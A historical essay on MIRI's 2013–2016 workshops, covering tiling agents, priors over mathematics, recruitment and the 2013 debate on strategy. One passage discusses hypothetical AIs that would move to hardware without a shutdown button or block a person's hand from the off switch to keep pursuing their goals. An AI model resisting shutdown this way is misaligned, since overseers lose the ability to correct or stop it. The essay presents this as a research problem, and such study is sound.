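Researchers have kept returning to the problem. *Tiling Agents*, an index of posts on it from 2013 to 2024, includes an extension of parametric polymorphism to infinite values of κ and an attempt to use logical induction. A more radical approach is to use probabilistic reasoning. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem fails for such reasoning, but he did not show that any probabilistic agent tiles.

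Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) prove some first theorems of this sort in *Understanding Trust*, and describe them as mathematical sketches. Their agents maximise expected payoff and need no proofs. An agent trusts its later self if it sees no advantage in changing what that later self will do, even when it has the chance.

Demski and colleagues begin with an updateless agent, which decides in advance how it will respond to everything it might observe. They call this set of responses its policy, and they assume the world is fair, meaning that payoffs depend on what an agent does and not on how its code is written. For any policy that includes self-modification, another policy produces the same behavior without it and, by fairness, earns the same payoff. Self-modification is therefore never strictly better. The proof takes a few lines, but they find it unsatisfying because the agent settles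 everything in a single calculation and never has to trust a later self.

Their main theorem concerns an agent that chooses one response at a time. The agent knows that it will follow the same rule later, but not what the rule will then recommend. A was in the same position with respect to B. The theorem assumes that each self-modification changes only one response and that the agent does not expect its present and later choices to interfere with each other.

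The most demanding assumption is that the agent rates "I will do whatever is best there" at least as highly as it would rate the best action if it knew which one that was. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They also concede that the agent has to reason about its own expectations, which needs something like the November 2012 theory of probabilistic reflection, and no program can compute that.

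*Tiling Without Omniscience*, a set of follow-up notes to the paper, relaxes the chess assumption. If the agent can misjudge the value of its future choices by up to some amount ε, then no self-modification looks better to it by more than that same ε. For trust to become complete, ε would have to shrink to zero as the agent learns, and do so uniformly across all the situations in which a self-modification might change its behaviour. The notes do not show that any agent achieves this.

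When Demski advertised for help with tiling in November 2024, in *Seeking Collaborators*, a commenter agreed that the problem mattered for an AI that rewrites itself all the way to superintelligence. But he would have been more excited by work that assumes some upper level of the learning algorithm stays fixed while the AI below it becomes very capable. That would avoid the Löbian obstacle by ruling out the kind of change that causes it.

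### A prior over mathematics

The workshops' second problem was how to reason about mathematical statements without knowing whether they are true. Someone unsure of the twin prime conjecture, for example, should become very slightly more confident in it each time a larger pair is found. A Less Wrong reader asked what it could mean to be 99% sure of a statement that is either always true or always false. One answer was to think of bets on long calculations. Two people can bet on whether there are at least a given number of twin primes below some limit, then buy more computing power to settle the bet.

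An agent that learns from evidence needs a prior, a set of probabilities to start from. Demski had presented one at a conference in December 2012. It is the probability that a sentence ends up in a theory that the following process builds at random:

1. Pick a sentence at random, favouring short ones. Each extra symbol halves the chance.
2. Add the sentence to the theory, unless it contradicts the sentences already there or follows from them.
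3. Repeat for ever.

A theory with simple axioms is thus likelier than one with complicated axioms, and every consistent sentence has some chance of getting in.

The July participants spent about a day going through Demski's paper. Demski thought its main fault was that examples could never raise the prior's probability for a generalisation close to 1. For example, however many even numbers are found to be sums of two primes, the sentence "there is an exception" remains consistent with all of them. The process might pick that sentence early, so its probability never falls below a fixed positive value.

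Demski hoped to find a prior under which the probability of any true Π₁ statement would approach 1 as its instances came in. The aim was limited to Π₁ statements because a prior that did this for generalisations of every complexity would, like one that satisfies the Gaifman condition with standard numbers, end up giving probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic, and no program could even approximate it. Under the Π₁ version, the probability that a consistent set of axioms is consistent would approach 1, since "no number codes a proof of a contradiction" is a Π₁ statement. The prior would also assign accurate probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, in roughly the sense of the November 2012 principle.

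### Sawin's theorem

During the July workshop, Sawin proved that even this modest demand has a bad consequence. Let P be a coherent assignment of probabilities that is certain of PA's axioms. Suppose some program can approximate P by producing, for each sentence, a sequence of guesses that converges to its probability, even if we can never tell how close the latest guess is. If P gives probability 1 to every true Π₁ statement, then it gives probability 0 to some true Π₂ statement.

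The diagonal lemma gives a short proof. Let D be a sentence equivalent to "P(D) = 0". In terms of the program, D means that for every positive fraction ε and every stage of the calculation, there is a later stage at which the guess for D is below ε. So D is a Π₂ statement.

Suppose that D is false. Then for some ε there is a stage after which the guess never drops below ε. "The guess never drops below ε after this stage" is a true Π₁ statement, so P gives it probability 1. It also refutes D, so P(D) = 0. But that is what D asserts, so D is true, which contradicts the supposition. Therefore D is true, and P(D) = 0.

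An agent with this prior could never recover from the mistake, because updating on evidence cannot raise a probability of exactly 0. Demski called this a hard failure, whereas the point of using probabilities was to fail softly, by being unsure where one does not know. How much this matters depends on which statements are affected. D is an artificial sentence about P itself, similar to the sentence K that caused problems for the earlier theory, and Demski was willing to tolerate such errors. But he worried that many more statements might be affected, and the theorem leaves open whether one like the twin prime conjecture could be among them.

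He thought the most promising response was to weaken coherence, so that the probabilities of a statement and its negation need not add up to 1. At the workshop, Herreshoff suggested an extreme version, which was to build the random theory from Π₁ statements only and leave undecided any more complicated statements that those neither prove nor refute.

### The 90% puzzle

In December, Christiano raised a different, statistical complaint about Demski's prior. Hahn (2013), in *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, sets it out for a mathematician with a finite memory, who assigns probabilities to only a finite set of sentences. The group had agreed on four requirements for a prior. It should be computable, with a quick way to approximate the effect of a new axiom. It should approach a limit as the set of sentences grows, whatever order they arrive in. It should not give a tiny probability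 to a short sentence that might be true. And given that 90% of a long list of statements are true, it should give each of them a probability of about 90%, unless logic dictates otherwise. Most of the discussion was about making this last requirement precise.

Let Q be a property about which we know nothing, so that Q(1), Q(2) and so on are logically independent of each other. Demski's prior gives each of them probability 1/2. Now suppose we learn that Q holds for exactly 90% of the numbers from 1 to 10¹⁰⁰, and ask about the number

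c = ⌊7^(7^(7^7)) × π⌋ mod 10¹⁰⁰.

In words, we multiply an enormous power of 7 by π, round down, and keep the last hundred digits. Nothing connects c to Q, so 90% seems the only sensible answer, but Demski's prior gives about 50%.

Hahn explains this by following the process after it has been given the 90% figure. It takes the numbers one at a time and tosses a fair coin to decide whether each has Q. After about 2 × 10⁹⁹ tosses, half of them have come out false, which uses up the whole 10% of exceptions, so the remaining 8 × 10⁹⁹ numbers must all have Q. If the process took the numbers in a random order, each would have a one-in-five chance of being decided by a coin toss and a four-in-five chance of having Q automatically, so its probability of having Q would be 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.9. But the process is more likely to pick short sentences early. Although c has a hundred digits and looks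 random, the formula above describes it in a few symbols, so c comes up among the coin tosses. In effect, the prior treats numbers with short descriptions as more likely to be exceptions.

A reader on Less Wrong thought that Hahn had conditioned incorrectly, and gave a small example with three independent statements a, b and c, where we learn that exactly one is true. Before we learn this, all eight combinations of true and false are equally likely. Proper conditioning rules out the five that do not fit and leaves three, still equally likely, so a has probability 1/3. Hahn's method starts by tossing a fair coin for a, so it gives 1/2. By the same reasoning, proper conditioning in the original puzzle gives every number exactly 90%.

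Hahn admitted that there might be "something fishy" in a report written in such a hurry, but then replied that the reader had left out the sentence q, "exactly one of a, b and c is true", which the process can also pick. Suppose the process settles a first, then q, then b and c. It makes a true half the time, and it makes q true half the time whether or not a is true. So among the theories that contain q, a is true in half, and b and c are each true in a quarter. Proper conditioning on q therefore still treats a differently from b and c.

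The reply seems right to me, judging by what the process does. The lopsidedness appears when the process settles q before the individual cases, and disappears if it settles q last. In the original puzzle, "exactly 90% of the numbers up to 10¹⁰⁰ have Q" is far shorter than most sentences about particular hundred-digit numbers, so the process will usually settle it early.

Demski was also unconvinced, for a different reason. His process also picks general statements, such as "Q holds for every number not divisible by 10", and learning about the 90% makes these much more likely. The cases of Q are then no longer independent, and the general statements could push the probability of Q(c) well above one half. Hahn replied with an example in which the data follow no simple rule and each case is randomly true with 90% probability. A further comment argued that theories implying roughly the right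 frequency would gain weight even then, but conceded that the probability for numbers with short descriptions might still end up closer to 50%.

Another reader proposed ignoring length and picking sentences uniformly. This removes the bias, but also the preference for simple theories that the prior was meant to provide. Hahn lists three unfinished ideas from the workshop. Christiano suggested choosing the coherent prior that maximises a quantity like entropy, a measure of how spread out probabilities are. The idea the group liked best was to rephrase the evidence as "a case drawn at random, with short ones favoured, has a 90% chance of being true", but the language would need new symbols to express that. The third idea was to use the fact that a list of statements, most of them true, can be compressed. Logical induction later met a version of the demand in a different way. For example, it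 learns to give each possible value of a distant digit of pi a probability of about 10%.

### Seven reports at once

The December participants had good reason to write up their results at once. At the end of the year, Sawin's July theorem was still available only in a short blog post by Demski, and MIRI said April's improvement to the reflection principle was still being written up. The tiling paper had taken about two months of researchers' time, a large part of what MIRI's few researchers could do in a year. MIRI also tried having other people do the writing. Yudkowsky posted rough thoughts on another open problem to a Facebook group, and Robby Bensinger and several helpers turned them into articles, the first of which came out in December.

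Fallenstein wrote three of the seven reports, and Hahn, Soares, Stiennon and Yudkowsky wrote one each. Only one report falls outside the problems described above. It connects tiling with an older puzzle about agents that rely on proofs. In the puzzle, an agent can take $5 or $10, and it looks for a proof about what each choice would bring. Suppose it finds a proof that it would get nothing by taking the $10. It then takes the $5, which makes "if it takes the $10, it gets nothing" true, because any "if" statement with a false condition is true. By Löb's theorem, such a proof can exist. Fallenstein showed that the system in the tiling paper narrowly avoids this problem but that a natural variant has it.

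Writing the reports quickly left gaps in them. Hahn's readers had to work out from the comments what he meant by conditioning, and Fallenstein left the conjecture about strength unchecked. Stiennon warned that Sawin's theorem "might already be in the literature", and nobody had looked. But the reports were public within days, while the people who had done the work still remembered it well enough to answer questions. The argument over the 90% puzzle also improved on the report that started it.

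## End of 2013: who had come, and the dispute over the strategy

Early in 2014 Luke Muehlhauser, who had helped to organise the workshops, reviewed the year's research for MIRI. He counted 35 researchers, including Yudkowsky, who had taken part in the five workshops of 2013, and seven more who had visited for the first day only. Fifteen of the 35 had doctorates: nine in mathematics, four in computer science, one in cognitive science and one jointly in philosophy and computer science. Three were women. Only three held a university post as assistant professor or above. The others were mostly graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and independent researchers, and nearly all the participants were under 30.

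According to MIRI's participant lists, 21 of the 35 participants attended only one workshop in 2013. Yudkowsky went to all five, Fallenstein to four, Christiano to three, and eleven others to two. Nik Weaver and Hannes Leitgeb, two of the most experienced visitors, had both worked on self-reference for their own reasons, but each came only for the first day of a workshop and so missed most of the work.

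MIRI received 227 applications through its form between June and December, not counting spam and applications Muehlhauser had rejected as hopeless. He judged 60 applicants promising and still had 47 applications to process. Of the 60, 23 attended a workshop in 2013, and MIRI had had little or no previous contact with about half of those 23.

That makes roughly a dozen new people in seven months, which is respectable for such a small organisation. This is the best available figure for how far the workshops reached beyond MIRI's circle, but it may be too high, because someone who had read Less Wrong for years without ever writing to MIRI would presumably count as a new contact but would hardly be an outsider.

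MIRI also asked first-time participants how happy they were to have come, on a scale from 0 to 10, and the median answer was 8.5. Guests tend to be polite after a week's stay, and the question did not measure whether the workshop changed what participants worked on afterwards. The 37 promising applicants who did not attend that year were an obvious comparison group, but Muehlhauser did not report what they went on to do.

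### Two researchers to hire

At the end of 2013 MIRI had five full-time employees, and only Yudkowsky was a researcher. Muehlhauser did not think four organisers to one researcher was excessive. Organisers were easier to find, and they could handle the grant proposals and events that take up an academic's time. But MIRI needed more researchers, and finding them was one of its three goals for the workshops.

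It met that goal. Muehlhauser expected to hire two of the year's participants in the first half of 2014, one of them subject to a visa, and by March he had announced in the newsletter that MIRI had hired two new researchers for its mathematical work. They were Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, who both appear as MIRI staff in the participant lists from May 2015.

Neither Fallenstein nor Soares had been working as a mathematician. Fallenstein had a first degree in mathematics from Vienna. According to MIRI's *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (2013), Fallenstein was studying mathematical models of human and animal behaviour at Bristol University, with logic and decision theory as a spare-time interest. Soares worked at Google and studied several textbooks from a list of recommended mathematics courses that MIRI had put online in March 2013. Muehlhauser thought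 Soares could not have attended the December workshop otherwise.

Going from one researcher to three was a large change for MIRI, but neither new researcher was an outsider won over by the workshops. Fallenstein had been writing about the Löbian obstacle on Less Wrong before the April workshop, and Soares had trained himself from MIRI's reading list and posted a guide to its tiling paper. At least in Fallenstein's case, the workshops served as a long trial, letting MIRI see how someone worked on its problems across four meetings before offering a job.

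### Results, and the work that did not follow

Another of the goals was research progress. Muehlhauser said it felt to him as if MIRI had published about as much progress in 2013 as in the previous twelve years combined. This did not surprise him, because MIRI had never before made publishing such work its main aim. He added that if unpublished work was included, Yudkowsky alone had achieved far more in those twelve years than MIRI and all its workshops had in 2013.

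Both comparisons are hard to interpret. For most of the review, Muehlhauser used "Friendly AI research" to mean whatever Yudkowsky regarded as Friendly AI research. MIRI was therefore comparing itself with its own past by its senior researcher's standards, and outside reviewers did not systematically examine the results until 2016.

The remaining goal was to interest more researchers in the problems. The tutorials had introduced about 35 participants and first-day visitors to problems they did not know well. Muehlhauser had hoped that many of them would then work on the problems independently, but fewer did.

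He blamed this partly on their inexperience. Older researchers would have known more of the related results and formal tools, had better habits for choosing what to try next, and had more practice writing journal papers. In December, for example, a senior logician might have saved the participants from having to rediscover an infinite list of sound theories.

He also blamed how MIRI explained itself. Leading researchers most often complained to him that the work was not formal enough, or not clear enough to follow without more effort than they cared to make. Jacob Steinhardt, the Stanford graduate student who had attended in April, told Muehlhauser in January 2014 that much of Yudkowsky's writing wasn't clear or concise, and that its strength was in winning readers over to a view (transcript in MIRI, 2014). Muehlhauser had raised the matter with Yudkowsky and found that they meant different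 things by clarity. Muehlhauser wanted readers to come away with an orderly overview of the ideas, while Yudkowsky wanted them to feel the conclusion viscerally. Steinhardt thought sceptical academics would prefer the overview.

A simpler explanation is that Muehlhauser looked too soon. He wrote his review within a few months of the last three workshops, and a graduate student who learned of a problem in November would not usually have a paper on it by the new year. Catrin Campbell-Moore attended the Oxford meeting and in 2015 published an article criticising the theory of November 2012. Her article was the kind of independent work Muehlhauser wanted, though given her interests she might well have written it without the workshop.

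### Mathematics for its own sake

Muehlhauser drew two lessons from the year that were hard to reconcile. One was that much of the research didn't need to mention AI. For every problem Yudkowsky had described, Muehlhauser had found earlier academic work on something similar. Economists had written a lot about combining many people's values by voting. Engineers had studied "adjustable autonomy", or how much a machine should do unsupervised. Jürgen Schmidhuber and Bas Steunebrink had written about programs that rewrite themselves, and Steunebrink came to the Oxford workshop. Muehlhauser didn't think any of this work had solved MIRI's problems, but it showed that MIRI could present them as ordinary questions in logic, philosophy or computer science, so that a mathematician could help simply because they found the Löbian obstacle interesting.

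The other lesson was that such a mathematician probably wouldn't help much. He told Steinhardt that people chose different parts of a problem depending on whether they had AI in mind or "just a math journal", so someone could spend all day on a question very close to the one MIRI cared about and produce nothing MIRI could use. He said that people who kept asking how an AI would use the result had made by far the most new progress.

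If he was right, one of MIRI's reasons for turning to mathematics had failed. In April 2013 it had hoped that mathematicians could work on its problems without sharing its views about AI. It now seemed MIRI would also have to persuade them about AI, a slow job it had hoped to avoid. But the evidence was weak, because the participants who cared most about AI, such as Christiano, LaVictoire and Fallenstein, had also been thinking about these problems the longest. A newcomer who cared about AI might have done no better than one who just liked logic.

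Nik Weaver was the sort of mathematician MIRI had hoped to attract. He was a professor at Washington University in St. Louis, known for his work in functional analysis, and had been writing about truth and circularity since about 2009 out of purely theoretical interest. In a February 2014 interview published by MIRI, *Nik Weaver on Paradoxes of Rational Agency*, he says he read Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's tiling paper and saw at once that his own ideas should apply to it.

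He illustrated the Löbian obstacle with a spaceship that you may build only if you know it won't blow up. A program you have proved reliable reports that a proof of the ship's safety exists. That isn't enough, so you have to go through the whole proof yourself, even though you already know you will find no mistake. You could instead adopt a rule that lets you build if you know a proof exists. But suppose you can show that the ship is safe if some conjecture is true, and that a proof of its safety exists if the conjecture is false. You don't know whether the conjecture is true, so neither rule lets you build.

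Weaver proposed letting agents act on a weaker kind of statement, "A is warranted", which means roughly that someone could assert A with perfect justification. In his system, both A and the existence of a proof of A imply that A is warranted. Whichever way the conjecture turns out, the ship's safety is warranted, so you can build it. You can't infer A from "A is warranted", so Löb's theorem isn't an obstacle.

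The same idea allows chains of successors. If it is enough for A to be warranted, it might also be enough for "A is warranted" to be warranted, and so on. An agent that accepts nine layers of this can build a successor that accepts only eight, because a proof of the eight-layer statement makes the nine-layer statement true. Weaver began with an infinite "nonstandard" number of layers to keep the chain from running out. He was not entirely satisfied, and felt that "something essential is missing" from the way everyone was describing the problem. He liked Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism best of the approaches then available.

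Weaver, a pure mathematician, took up the problem MIRI cared about and proposed his own solution. When Muehlhauser asked what use such research might be, Weaver compared it to the rest of pure mathematics, most of which never matters in practice while a little of it matters a great deal. His work is evidence against Muehlhauser's pessimism about people without a special interest in AI. It is weak evidence that the workshops were effective, though, since Weaver's interest began with a paper and he came to Berkeley for one day.

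John Baez, a professor at the University of California, Riverside, stayed for longer and took part in the December workshop. Readers of *Results from MIRI's December workshop* could start with his blog post introducing its two main themes. He already knew MIRI, having interviewed Yudkowsky for his online column in 2011. His own practical concern was climate change.

MIRI's *John Baez on Research Tactics*, an interview from early 2014, suggests why a week might not be enough to recruit someone like him, though it doesn't discuss the workshop. Baez kept long lists of questions and returned to them on and off for years. He started serious work on one only when he thought it was important and could already see how to solve it. Few people would reach that point with an unfamiliar problem in seven days. He also recommended looking for problems in the gaps between disciplines, where MIRI's problems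 were, and offering busy experts clear explanations as "gifts", which was roughly what such experts had told Muehlhauser they weren't getting.

Other visitors found the format useful because it gave them time to think about a problem with people who shared their interest in it. Abram Demski, then at the University of Southern California, had made little progress on his prior over mathematical statements since submitting his paper on it, and the July workshop let him return to the subject.

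### The argument of October 2013

Some people who shared MIRI's concern about AI doubted its whole approach. On 27 October 2013, Holden Karnofsky, who jointly ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, called a meeting with Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky. Steinhardt and Dario Amodei also attended. Amodei was then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford and later became head of the AI company Anthropic. The edited transcript runs to 62 pages. Steinhardt drafted a summary of the disagreements, Yudkowsky rewrote several statements of his position that he thought Steinhardt had got wrong, and MIRI (2014) published the result once all five were happy with it.

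Steinhardt had questioned whether self-reference was an important problem in AI, and Yudkowsky's answer surprised him. Yudkowsky said, in the transcript that Open Philanthropy published, that the Löbian obstacle was not a big obstacle to AI. He said it might never arise in whatever theory of AI eventually worked, or somebody might find a very simple way round it. He valued the problem because it was "crisp", a precise question about self-reference that other people could start on at once. He found such questions extremely hard to separate from the rest of the subject.

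Steinhardt had heard him call it "not a big obstacle" several times, and had always taken this to mean a small one. He also admitted he had only skimmed the tiling paper. Yudkowsky could not understand why the point was so hard to get across. But Steinhardt had been at the April workshop, where this was one of the main problems, and if he could leave without knowing why MIRI was working on it, the complaints about clarity were fair.

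Yudkowsky had a better argument for studying self-reference in general. He thought an AI should use probabilities to reason about the outside world, where logic was a terrible fit, and keep something like proof for rewriting its own code. Otherwise each rewrite might add a separate chance of error. If that chance were 1% for a serious mistake, an AI would have only about a 37% chance of getting through a hundred rewrites without one. Steinhardt accepted that self-modification was a useful way to look at AI, but thought there were others.

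He was much more interested in how an AI could acquire the right goal when nobody can write that goal down. He suggested assuming unlimited computing power, to see whether the problem could be solved even then. Yudkowsky offered a version in which an AI must learn what a species wants by studying its brains, without gaining any reason to alter them to make its task easier. He agreed that the problem mattered but could not yet state it as precisely as the Löbian obstacle.

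### Trying to hand over a problem

Near the end of the meeting, the two of them tried to turn another concern into a problem that an academic could solve. Yudkowsky asked for an AI that rewrites itself but always keeps the code for its shutdown button. Steinhardt thought known techniques might do it, by making any program read a certain input every thousand steps and stop if the input is 1.

Yudkowsky objected that this was a fact about the machine and had nothing to do with the agent's reasons. An AI that wants to build the tallest possible stack of red blocks has a motive to move to a machine with no button, because shutting down would mean a shorter stack. Steinhardt then proposed an AI that builds as high as it can under the rule that it must shut down whenever a light in the sky comes on. Yudkowsky asked what such an AI would do if it saw someone reaching for the light's switch. It could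 block the person's hand without breaking the rule, and Steinhardt agreed that it would.

By then he understood the problem and had decided it was the wrong one to work on for now. The hard version seemed to depend on several other problems, such as how an AI should reason about itself as part of its surroundings, and he would have tackled one of those first. Yudkowsky thought this meant the problem was not crisp enough yet. Steinhardt said one could state it crisply, but the statement would have to include all the other problems.

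The exchange bears on a broader disagreement about how to approach academics. Amodei thought it would be enough to describe a problem in plain English and argue for why it mattered, because academics are trained to make a problem precise once they understand it. Yudkowsky did not want to rely on that. He believed MIRI had to solve between half and four-fifths of a problem before anyone outside would take it over, and he estimated that stating the Löbian obstacle was about half the work. Steinhardt partly agreed with him, because academics will often finish an easy last step if it gets them a paper. But in this exchange, a capable computer scientist who was keen to help needed several attempts to agree with Yudkowsky on what the question was, even with Yudkowsky there to correct him. A workshop at least allowed for both the long conversations that Amodei's approach would have needed and the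 research that Yudkowsky wanted done first.

### Which researchers, and when

Karnofsky thought the problem was far too big for a team chosen and trained by Yudkowsky, and that it needed a large, decentralised academic field, something like string theory. He wanted MIRI to spend more time with people like Steinhardt, who worked on AI, and less with whichever academics happened to pay it attention. He thought academics mainly lacked a willingness to choose problems by their importance, and would be perfectly good at AI safety if some other motive brought them to it.

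Yudkowsky replied that they also lacked other skills. He said that experts in computer security are trained to attack their own designs, but people who proposed ways to make AI safe hardly ever seemed to ask how their ideas might fail. The others were unconvinced. They objected that fields often criticise ideas well even when the individuals in them don't, because researchers have an incentive to find fault with each other, and that all his evidence came from people who had spent a few hours on a subject that barely existed. Steinhardt suggested ignoring the quality of a newcomer's proposals for at least the first hundred hours and looking at more general abilities instead.

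Yudkowsky admitted that he had no good theory of why other people made so little progress. He said he would believe in the skill when he saw it, and named Fallenstein, who had worked on the problems for many weeks, as someone who might be developing it. Fallenstein's example fits Steinhardt's advice and suggests that one week-long workshop was too short to judge most people.

The dispute was partly a misunderstanding. Muehlhauser was baffled to hear that MIRI did not want to engage with academia, since he spent much of his day doing what he saw as exactly that, and Yudkowsky had just lectured at MIT. But Yudkowsky's visit had not been entirely encouraging. He had talked there with someone who worked on type theory, a branch of logic that programmers use, about proving that an AI's changes to itself are correct. The conversation soon turned to why anyone would want an AI's goals to stay fixed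 instead of letting it go its own way, so even a specialist in a closely related field first had to be persuaded that there was a problem.

The longest argument was over whether an AI's builders must design it for safety from the beginning. Yudkowsky's example was an AI that makes people happy in ten thousand tests, where it can do so only by getting them to smile. Once it becomes powerful enough to produce smiling faces directly, it fills the world with them. Good test results don't guarantee safety, because the AI is now in a situation its builders didn't test.

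Steinhardt and Amodei thought such a crude AI would fail long before it became dangerous. Any system that works in the real world has to cope with constant change, and one that confused smiles with happiness would understand people too poorly to get far. Yudkowsky answered that the AI would know the difference perfectly well, but its goal had only ever been smiles, and the programmers had misunderstood it. An AI can correct false beliefs when they lead to bad predictions, but no observation will show it that its goal is wrong.

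That seems a good answer to the objection about competence, but it doesn't show that safety must come first in the design. On this question the two sides were closer than they sounded. Yudkowsky was happy to use a vision system that had learned from data, as long as people understood the learning method and the system didn't control how the AI changed itself. Steinhardt thought that the more technical research people did on safety, the later in development they could add it, and that starting early would take less research but much more persuasion. Karnofsky expected better AI tools to make the hardest questions easier, so it seemed odd to him to work on them now with pure theory. Yudkowsky feared that the tools would arrive too late to use.

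They came closest to the root of their disagreement when discussing whether people would be able to see what an AI was thinking. Yudkowsky said that if safe AI turned out to be much easier than he expected, it would be because seeing an AI's thoughts had turned out to be easier too, and Amodei called that the linchpin of the debate. In the same conversation Yudkowsky suggested that neural networks had lost out to other methods, and Steinhardt told him they were the hottest thing around. Steinhardt was right, and his knowledge of the field is a point in favour of Karnofsky's advice to talk to AI researchers. But neural networks are also notoriously hard to see inside, which is the difficulty Yudkowsky was worried about.

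### January 2014

When Steinhardt and Muehlhauser met again on 21 January, they talked mostly about how to attract researchers. Steinhardt would have made the case without mentioning superintelligence, arguing that computer systems were becoming more autonomous, people were relying on them more, and somebody had to work out how to prevent unacceptable errors. He thought researchers would respond better to a clearly identified next problem than to an argument that the whole area was important. His candidate was turning what we intuitively want from a program into formal requirements. He said the people who prove programs correct would be delighted with progress on this, but few of them tried because it was known to be hard and nobody could see a good way to start.

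Muehlhauser had already drafted something along these lines, titled "Trustworthy autonomous programs". He thought that program synthesis, in which a computer writes a program to meet a given specification, might be more useful than decision theory, though he wasn't sure. Steinhardt had the same intuition. He couldn't advise MIRI on how to convince AI researchers that decision theory was relevant, because he didn't think it was likely to be.

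Muehlhauser saw that the new description would appeal to far more researchers. But some people he had shown it to feared that it would lead to work of almost no value, and Muehlhauser doubted that it would bring anyone to the problems Yudkowsky considered useful.

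## 2014 to 2016: veterans, local groups and introductory weekends

MIRI held five workshops in 2013 but only one in 2014. It had found that newcomers could rarely add much to the research in a week, because they first needed better tutorials and more time with the problems. So in mid-2014 MIRI decided to keep its research workshops mostly for "veterans", people who had long followed its work, and to look for new researchers in other ways. It also wanted to give its few researchers time to write up old results. Individual visits partly replaced the workshops. According to MIRI, at least eight researchers came to Berkeley for days or weeks during 2014, among them Nik Weaver, Abram Demski and Vladimir Slepnev.

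### Nine veterans in May 2014

The year's only workshop ran from 3 to 11 May. All four participants from the November 2012 workshop attended, along with Fallenstein, LaVictoire, Soares, Stiennon and Qiaochu Yuan. Two short reports describe what they worked on.

In *Loudness*, Fallenstein and Stiennon (2014) discuss an AI that is unsure what people want. Suppose it thinks that making paperclips and making staples are equally likely to be the right goal. Plan A scores 0.6 if the goal is paperclips and 0 if it is staples, while plan B scores 0 and 0.8. On average B wins, by 0.4 to 0.3. But the scale for each goal is arbitrary. Doubling every paperclip score leaves the ranking of outcomes and gambles under that goal unchanged, yet plan A now wins by 0.6 to 0.4. Raising the probability of paperclips from 1/2 to 2/3 would have had the same effect on the choice.

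Fallenstein and Stiennon show that, in general, the AI's choices depend on a single number for each possible goal, its "loudness", which combines probability and scale. This simplifies the problem but doesn't solve it, because people have some idea of how probable a goal is, but much less of how much weight to give its preferences relative to another goal's.

In the second report, Yudkowsky returned to tiling, this time with agents that maximise expected payoff and replace themselves after each choice. According to MIRI, the group's first condition for such agents to choose successors like themselves ran into the "optimizer's curse". An agent has often overestimated the option it rates highest, so picking that option at every stage is not best. The group got its agents to tile only by constructing an "extremely artificial" function. Both reports clearly came out of the workshop, but their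 results were limited.

### Local groups

Later that month MIRI launched MIRIx, which paid for mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers to organise their own meetings (MIRI, 2014). A meeting could be a research workshop lasting several days, or a few friends reading MIRI's papers and going out to dinner. MIRI was supporting eight groups by the summer (MIRI, 2014). By early 2015 there were 14, and about 85 people had attended at least once.

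In February 2015 Sam Eisenstat, who later contributed to the work on logical induction, ran a one-day session in Waterloo, Ontario. *MIRIxUW workshop report* (Eisenstat, 2015) records that four people came. They had three papers on logical uncertainty to discuss, by Fallenstein, Christiano and Demski, and spent most of the day on Christiano's. They worked out why its rule for updating probabilities used a particular measure of distance, and one of them noticed a connection with quantum logic. Eisenstat explained why priors similar to Fallenstein's were "dogmatic", meaning too certain to allow proper learning. Afterwards he thought the group should learn more logic, and he offered to lecture on it.

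The Seattle group got further. Its host, Quinn Maurmann, had taken notes on the November 2012 paper a year before. Discussions at a session in the summer of 2014 led to his post on a probabilistic version of Löb's theorem.

Both sessions sound like good reading groups, roughly the preparation newcomers had lacked in 2013. Eisenstat and Maurmann each later attended an introductory workshop in May 2015. Other groups helped explain or extend the work. LaVictoire's primer, *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research*, began as a talk at a MIRIx workshop, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) thanked the Oxford group for analysing and expanding MIRI's research agenda. But the figure of 85 includes anyone who came to one meeting, so it doesn't show how many people did research.

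### Six introductory workshops

By 2015 MIRI had many more people to choose from. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, and in January 2015 FLI brought leading AI researchers to a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. MIRI's *An Astounding Year*, written that summer, says the new workshops were meant to find more people who could do MIRI's kind of research. MIRI invited promising applicants and MIRIx members.

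Each workshop lasted three days and covered decision theory, logical uncertainty or "Vingean reflection", MIRI's name for reasoning about a successor too clever to predict in detail. The same four staff members attended all six: Fallenstein, LaVictoire, Soares and Yudkowsky. Five visitors joined them at the first and seven at each of the others.

The six workshops that summer reached 40 people from outside MIRI's staff, none of whom attended more than one. About two-thirds gave a university or research institute as their affiliation. Five had attended a workshop in 2013, and the other 35 were newcomers. By the end of 2016, nine of the 40 had been listed as participants in later workshops, and two more, Jan Leike and Owain Evans, had taken part in MIRI's 2016 colloquium. Nine of these 11 had been newcomers in 2015.

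A return rate of about a quarter is fair for such short meetings. The true figure may be higher, because MIRI did not publish names for the four colloquium workshops. But some of the newcomers already had ties to MIRI. Scott Garrabrant, who attended the first workshop and joined the staff in December 2015, had visited MIRI in 2014. The other three researchers MIRI hired in 2015, LaVictoire, Jessica Taylor and Andrew Critch, had all attended the April 2013 workshop.

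Participants posted their projects on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a public site MIRI had launched that year, so other people could quickly correct the work. At the first workshop, Garrabrant proposed a conjecture about logical counterfactuals, which are claims about what would follow if a program gave an output it does not in fact give. An agent needs such claims to compare its options, but some misleading ones can also be proved, as in the $5 and $10 puzzle. The hope was that proof length could help separate sound claims from misleading ones.

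Eisenstat, who was at the same workshop, refuted the conjecture and then a revised version. Participants in the last workshop, in August, returned to the question. Malo Bourgon (2016), MIRI's chief operating officer, reports that MIRI eventually rejected the approach. The workshops mattered here despite the negative outcome, since they supplied both the conjecture and the person who refuted it.

### The summer fellows

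In July 2015 MIRI paid CFAR, the rationality training group it had spun off, to run a three-week summer fellows programme for mathematicians and computer scientists. At an introductory workshop, participants learned one set of problems and immediately started working on them. The fellows programme was also meant to improve how participants thought about research in general, and it had no formal entry requirements.

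The schedule for the second programme, in June 2016, shows the difference. MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016) describes 16 days with 14 participants, from undergraduates to assistant professors. They began with a four-day CFAR retreat and a two-day course on MIRI's research before spending three days working on problems together, much as at a workshop. The last three days included forecasting practice and individual talks with MIRI's researchers.

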